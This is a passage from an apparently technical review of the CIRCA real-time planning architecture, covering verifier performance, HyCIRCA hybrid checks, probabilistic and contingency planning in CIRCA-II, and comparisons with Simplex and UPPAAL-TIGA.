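| Combat aircraft releasing chaff against radar | 2,880 | 28.9 s | 2.5 s | 1.7 s |

With dynamic abstraction, the new verifier beat the conventional one on all 20 problems. With the older forward search, it did better on 16 and worse on three, and neither could solve the full Puma problem in 20 minutes. Kronos took about 7 seconds even on a problem with at most 72 states, which the new verifier's version of the CSM solved in 0.3 seconds or less. These results measure Kronos as a component of CIRCA, not as a general tool. The new verifier's task was also harder, because it used a slightly more detailed model of the RTS.

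With the new verifier, forward search was faster than dynamic abstraction on 14 of the 20 problems. In one version of the Puma task, forward search took 0.5 seconds and dynamic abstraction took 80. But dynamic abstraction was faster on the six problems that took forward search longest, including the full Puma problem. On two of the others, it cut the time from more than 7 minutes to under 6 seconds.

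### HyCIRCA and continuous motion

A timed automaton can represent how long a process takes but not how quantities such as speed and fuel change during it. Between 2016 and 2018, SIFT and Carnegie Mellon University developed HyCIRCA for the US Air Force to model these changes. The CSM still plans without clocks and checks its controllers as timed automata. If a controller passes, HyCIRCA translates it into a hybrid automaton, which combines discrete states with equations for continuous change. Carnegie Mellon's program dReach encodes whether this model can reach failure as logical formulas, and its solver dReal tries to satisfy them.

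One of Goldman and colleagues' examples is a firefighting drone with a low-fuel light. In the timed model, the drone fails if it hasn't started its emergency return within 20 time units of the light coming on. In reality, the light comes on when a fixed amount of fuel remains. Whether the drone gets home depends on its distance from base and how quickly it burns fuel, which depends on its speed. The hybrid model includes these quantities, so it can show when a return that starts on time will still end in a crash.

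Reasoning exactly about such equations takes an enormous amount of computation or is impossible, so dReal allows a small error, δ. For example, it accepts a value within δ of zero where the exact model requires zero. Everything that can happen in the exact model can also happen in this looser one, so if the looser model can't reach failure, the system is safe. But if the looser model can reach failure, the exact one might still be safe. A drone that would land with a tiny amount of fuel left might get a verdict of "unsafe" because an error of δ would empty the tank. The HyCIRCA team argues that such a system should not pass anyway, because a minor change in its surroundings could make it fail.

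The "safe" verdict is also limited, because dReach examines only a chosen number of changes between discrete states and a limited time in each. Unlike the timed check, the verdict therefore doesn't cover a controller that runs indefinitely.

The team originally planned to use dReal incrementally, as it did the timed verifier. It built a version that called dReach during synthesis, after the timed check, but according to the introduction to the final report, the hybrid check required so much computation that the team used it only on finished controllers. The report gives no running times for these checks, so it doesn't show how large a controller dReach could handle.

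HyCIRCA also strengthened CIRCA's guarantees about goals. The original planner checked only that each goal held in at least one reachable state. The new version can check that the machine will always reach a goal, or that it will reach the goal and stay there. In one test, the CSM first built a safe controller that achieved its goal immediately but left a trap that would later undo it. The goal check found the problem, and the CSM went back and revised the controller to disarm the trap first. This check also has to wait until the controller is complete, because a partial controller that hasn't reached its goal may still reach it once the CSM adds more actions.

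In other tests, on a nine-by-nine grid where wind could push a robot off the edge, better search guidance reduced planning time from 96 seconds to 30. With a simpler description of the actions, it reduced the time from 27 seconds to 3.4.

HyCIRCA's mission planner also used dReal to work out the timing of plans that another program, SHOP2, had built by breaking large tasks into smaller ones. dReal's error is a problem here because a plan that almost satisfies the constraints may not work, so the team added random sampling to look for exact solutions. In problems about refuelling a generator, the mission planner was slower than a rival called SMTPlan on small cases but faster on large ones. It also did much better than SMTPlan on the firefighting problems, and about as well as CoLin, a planner built for quantities that change at a constant rate. The final report has the placeholder "FIXME"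 where the number of trials should be, so it's unclear how reliable the average times are.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers separately extended dReal to more complicated requirements, such as requiring a signal to settle within a certain time and then stay within limits. They verified the stability of the Brusselator, a standard model of an oscillating chemical reaction. They also worked on requirements for a car's powertrain controller, but had no automatic way to convert the formulas for the more complex ones into automata.

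## What do the guarantees leave out, and what does CIRCA offer assured autonomy?

CIRCA proves that a model of the machine and its surroundings cannot reach failure. The proof carries over to the real machine only if several things are true that CIRCA cannot check for itself. Musliner and colleagues set them out in the 1995 paper:

- The model includes every event and process that could matter, every kind of failure, and the shortest time each process could take.
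- The sensors can tell apart situations that call for different actions, and what they report stays true until the action ends.
- Actions always succeed.
- Every test and action has a known worst-case execution time.
- Every state the machine might start in is safe.
- The machine can always stay within some limited set of safe states while the AIS plans.

All but the last item on this list apply to any system with guaranteed response times. For example, performing an action before its deadline guarantees nothing if the action might not work. The last item is specific to CIRCA. A mobile robot satisfies it by standing still, and the Puma satisfies it by stacking unknown parts on the table.

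To meet the sensing requirement, the RTS has to detect only enough to choose the right action. For example, a new part may arrive undetected while the Puma arm is responding to the emergency light. This does no harm, because the arm would have to finish with the light first anyway, and the planner has already allowed for the delay.

Later versions also relaxed the requirement that actions succeed. Goldman and colleagues explain that an action can have several outcomes, so starting an engine may or may not work. But if every attempt might fail, then in the worst case they all do, so CIRCA still can't rely on the engine to prevent a disaster.

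When several machines share a response, each also has to rely on the others. One drone might detect a threat that only another can deal with. The first must check for the threat often enough and send its message quickly enough, and the second must check for messages often enough to act before the deadline. If either can't build a plan that meets the timing it agreed to, it has to tell the other.

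### Why a reading must stay true

Musliner and colleagues illustrate the second assumption with a controller that demolishes a building. Sensors on the doors confirm that nobody is inside, and the controller sets off the explosives. But someone could walk in just after the check. Checking more often doesn't solve this, because there is always some delay between the last check and the explosion.

Their solution is to put a ring of sensors several metres from the building. If nobody has crossed the ring, nobody can reach the doors for the next few seconds. That period must be at least as long as the worst-case execution time of the whole TAP. For example, if the check and the detonation together take up to half a second, and nobody can run faster than 10 metres per second, the ring must be at least 5 metres from the doors.

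Musliner and colleagues call this property predictive sufficiency. It depends on knowledge about people as well as on the sensors, and someone on a motorcycle could invalidate it. A verifier that checks for races could reject the plan that uses door sensors, but a designer would still have to come up with the ring.

### Is a proof worth having if the model may be wrong?

CIRCA's guarantee no longer holds if its model omits a possible event or a sensor fails. The real world is uncertain, and no model covers all of it. Atkins and Durfee (1996), in *Building a Plan with Real-Time Execution Guarantees*, consider it virtually impossible to give a planner comprehensive knowledge, especially in fields that experts don't fully understand.

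Musliner and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the model. But following the real-time researcher John Stankovic, they argue that the possibility of the model being wrong doesn't justify adding to the risk by not trying to guarantee performance. They compare two ways of sending vital data over a network. One sends the data once with no error correction, and the other corrects every known type of error. An unknown type could still make the second method fail, but they argue that everyone would choose it if the Space Shuttle's survival depended on the data.

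Making the guarantee takes effort, and the system must reserve processor time for worst cases that rarely happen. In return, the designer learns in advance which situations the system can handle. A failed attempt to make the guarantee is also useful, because it shows that the machine lacks the resources for its task. The Puma's designer, for example, could then slow the conveyor belt.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who would drop the proof and change nothing else, but it doesn't show that a guarantee's benefits always outweigh its drawbacks. Time reserved for the dangers in the model can't be used to watch for others. Insisting on a guarantee can also change what a machine does, which the network example doesn't show because both methods send the same data.

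Goldman and colleagues gave CIRCA a model of an aircraft whose landing gear could fail, with no way to repair it or to land safely without it. CIRCA quickly found a safe plan, which was never to take off. The plan was correct by CIRCA's standard, which puts safety before every task-level goal. In a domain where no plan is completely safe, the original CIRCA finds no plan.

### Accepting a measured risk

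Probabilistic CIRCA leaves out the least likely transitions to failure until it can guarantee that it will preempt the rest. It then adds up the probabilities of the omitted transitions to get the risk of following the plan. The aircraft can take off if its operators consider that risk acceptable. Atkins and Durfee describe this as relaxing a 100% guarantee of safety to, say, 99.99%.

The figure is only as reliable as the probabilities it is based on. In their 1996 version, the user had to specify how each transition's probability changed over time, which they call a daunting task. The planner's estimates could also be significantly wrong when the world could return to an earlier state, as an aircraft does in a holding pattern.

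Musliner later worked with Håkan Younes on a more precise version, which replaces each fixed worst-case delay with a probability distribution. Nobody can calculate the exact probability of failure in such a model, so they estimated it by simulating the plan many times. They derived formal bounds on how many simulations they needed to show, at a chosen confidence level, that a plan was safe enough.

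If a plan fails with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.0001, this drops below 5% after about 30,000 runs, so 30,000 simulations without a failure would give 95% confidence that the plan is at least 99.99% safe. However, the simulations use the same model as the planner, so they can't reveal an event that the model omits.

### CIRCA-II and the states a plan doesn't cover

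A failure left out of the plan can still happen. Ella Atkins, who took over the original architecture at Michigan after Musliner graduated, developed CIRCA-II partly to deal with this problem. The fullest account is her doctoral thesis, *Plan Generation and Hard Real-Time Execution with Application to Safe, Autonomous Flight* (Atkins, 1999), which Durfee and Shin supervised. CIRCA-II is separate from the model-checking work at Honeywell.

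A machine with limited sensors and processing time won't notice anything unexpected unless looking for it is one of its tasks. CIRCA's planner therefore adds TAPs that detect three kinds of state, which Atkins and Durfee (1997), in *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States*, define as follows:

- A removed state is one that the planner left out because it was unlikely.
- An imminent-failure state is one that the planner thought the machine could not reach, but from which a single known transition leads to failure.
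- A dead-end state is safe, but the plan has no route from it to the goal.

When one of these TAPs detects such a state, the RTS reports it to the AIS. The AIS works out every state the machine could reach during replanning and builds a new plan that covers them all. This method can still recognise only situations that the model's features can describe, and it relies on the model including every transition that leads directly to failure.

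Atkins and Durfee tested the method on a simulated F-16 whose landing gear retracted just after it began its final approach:

| Test | What the planner knew | State detected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not that the gear could retract | None (detection off) | Landed with the gear up and crashed |
| 2 | The gear could retract | None (detection off) | Flew straight ahead until it ran out of fuel and crashed |
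| 3 | The gear could retract, but not how to lower it | Dead end | Circled until it ran out of fuel and crashed |
| 4 | Same as test 3 | Dead end | The gear came down by itself while the aircraft circled, and it landed |
| 5 | The gear could retract, and how to lower it | Dead end | Lowered the gear and landed |
| 6 | Retraction was unlikely, and lowering the gear was slow | Removed | Lowered the gear and landed |
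| 7 | How to lower the gear, but not that it could retract | Imminent failure | Lowered the gear and landed |

Test 7 is the most interesting because the aircraft recovered from an event missing from its model. It could recover because the model did include the fact that landing with the gear up causes a crash. The tests also assumed that the aircraft was high enough and far enough from the runway for the AIS to finish a new plan in time.

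That assumption is a weak point, because an aircraft in flight has no state in which it can wait indefinitely. CIRCA-II therefore prepares contingency plans before the flight and caches them so it can retrieve them by a deadline. Some are meant only to gain time for replanning, for example by putting the aircraft into a holding pattern.

Atkins tried this on a simulated flight around an airfield. The model had 50,176 possible states, of which the planner generated about 200. When Atkins made the actions slower, so that the timetable could not fit every reaction, CIRCA-II left out landing gear failure and cached a plan for going around again. If the gear never came down, the aircraft would keep circling until it ran out of fuel, because the model did not include running out of fuel.

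In another simulation, a combat drone faced radar-guided missiles at high altitude and infrared missiles near the ground. Atkins designed the model so that no single plan had time to respond to both. Infrared missiles were the more likely threat at any given moment near the ground, but the drone spent most of the mission high up. CIRCA-II calculated an 80% chance that it would meet a radar-guided missile and a 24% chance that it would meet an infrared one.

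| Plan | Calculated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Ignore radar-guided missiles | 20% |
| Ignore infrared missiles | 76% |
| Switch to a cached plan when an infrared missile appears | 100% |

These percentages come from the model, not from a count of successful flights. They assume that a missile always hits if the plan ignores it and never hits if the plan responds. Atkins chose the underlying probabilities for illustration instead of taking them from real statistics. The comparison still shows why the planner has to consider how likely the machine is to be in a given state, as well as which threat is more likely in that state.

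### When the computer itself fails

*Planning and Resource Allocation for Hard Real-time, Fault-Tolerant Plan Execution* (Atkins, Abdelzaher and colleagues, 2001) extended the cache to faults in the machine's own hardware. CIRCA-II builds a workable plan for each fault on a list and switches to it when the fault occurs. If a plan needs too much of some resource, a new module identifies the most demanding task and the planner tries to replace it.

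In one example, an aircraft has two processors and two guaranteed tasks, avoiding collisions and staying on course. These tasks take up 92% of the two processors' time, but would need 183% of one processor's. The planner first replaces collision avoidance with declaring an emergency, which also requires a task for following directions from air traffic control. This plan still needs 133% of one processor's time, so the planner then drops the original course-keeping task, which reduces the load to 67%.

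The final plan is safe only if air traffic control clears the airspace and sends the right directions, so the guarantee now depends on people outside the aircraft. It also covers only the faults on the list. Atkins and colleagues were still building the scheduler that would run such plans, so they report no results from running them.

Atkins's thesis also tests another response, running the same tasks less often. The simulated F-16 was stable when its control task ran every 0.2 seconds or every second, but not when it ran every 5 seconds. When one of two processors failed, the outcome depended on how much value the designer had assigned to firing missiles. With a low value, the aircraft remained stable but couldn't fire at most targets. With a high value, it kept responding quickly to targets but eventually became unstable and crashed. A separate scheduling service made these choices, and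 Atkins had not yet built it into CIRCA-II.

The Michigan team also built a radio-controlled aircraft with an eleven-foot wingspan, which a human pilot could take over at any time. Electrical noise and power failures delayed its test flights, so the thesis contains no data from real flights under CIRCA-II. The 2001 paper describes the experiments with this aircraft as still in progress. Atkins expected flight-control researchers to largely ignore the work in its existing form, but hoped to win them over with later experiments.

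### Rationing planning time

The original design let the AIS take as long as it needed, but a mission may not allow that much time. In the versions that Goldman and colleagues describe, an Adaptive Mission Planner divides a mission into phases, such as approaching a target, attacking it and leaving, and decides how much time the CSM should spend planning each one. The earliest method simplified the planning problems when time was short. A later one treated the decision as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices with uncertain results. Solving that model exactly could take too long, so the group used a short-sighted approximation, which needed very little computation and did well in their experiments. Because planning time is limited, a phase may begin with a plan that deals with fewer threats or goals than a longer search would have allowed.

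### CIRCA and other ways of assuring autonomy

Assured autonomy means giving evidence that an autonomous system will behave acceptably. CIRCA's evidence is a proof about each control plan, completed before the plan runs. Other methods apply proof at a different point.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, combines a complex, unverified controller with a simple one that engineers trust. A monitor switches control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. Engineers now call this general approach runtime assurance.

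The tool UPPAAL-TIGA treats control as a game between a controller and its environment, modeled as timed automata. It looks for a strategy that wins no matter what the environment does, for example by never letting the system reach failure.

| Method | What it proves | When | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCA | The model cannot reach failure while the plan runs | Before each plan runs, possibly during a mission | The control plan and its timetable |
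| Simplex and runtime assurance | The trusted controller can keep the machine safe after a handover | Before operation, with a monitor checking the machine's state during it | The trusted controller and the rule for switching to it |
| UPPAAL-TIGA | The strategy wins against every behaviour in the model | Usually at design time | The strategy |

CIRCA has most in common with UPPAAL-TIGA, since both search for a controller that can withstand the worst the environment might do. A UPPAAL-TIGA strategy can depend on exact clock values, which a CIRCA controller cannot read, so UPPAAL-TIGA may find a controller where CIRCA finds none. But CIRCA also has to fit its reactions into a schedule for a processor that checks its sensors one after another. Engineers using a timed-game strategy like UPPAAL-TIGA's still have to show that real hardware can carry it out on time.

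The difference from Simplex matters most for systems that learn. Simplex lets an unverified controller, such as a neural network, run the machine most of the time, whereas the unpredictable part of CIRCA only proposes plans. A learned planner could therefore work inside the AIS, as long as a trusted verifier and scheduler checked everything it produced. Neither design protects against a learned vision system that misreads the scene, because CIRCA's proof assumes that its tests return correct results and a Simplex monitor needs accurate information about the machine's state.

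Switching to a cached plan in CIRCA-II resembles the handover in Simplex, but it happens later. Simplex is supposed to switch while the trusted controller can still recover, whereas CIRCA-II switches after the machine has entered a state that its plan doesn't cover. CIRCA-II then has to retrieve a new plan before a failure occurs. Atkins acknowledges that it can't do this quickly enough if the cache grows too large.

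According to the 2018 HyCIRCA report, most of CIRCA's capabilities were still available in the code. The report also raises the question of how cautious the simpler timed model should be when a more accurate hybrid check follows. The CSM rejects some safe controllers if the model is cautious, but if the model is less cautious, it accepts more controllers that then fail the slow hybrid check.
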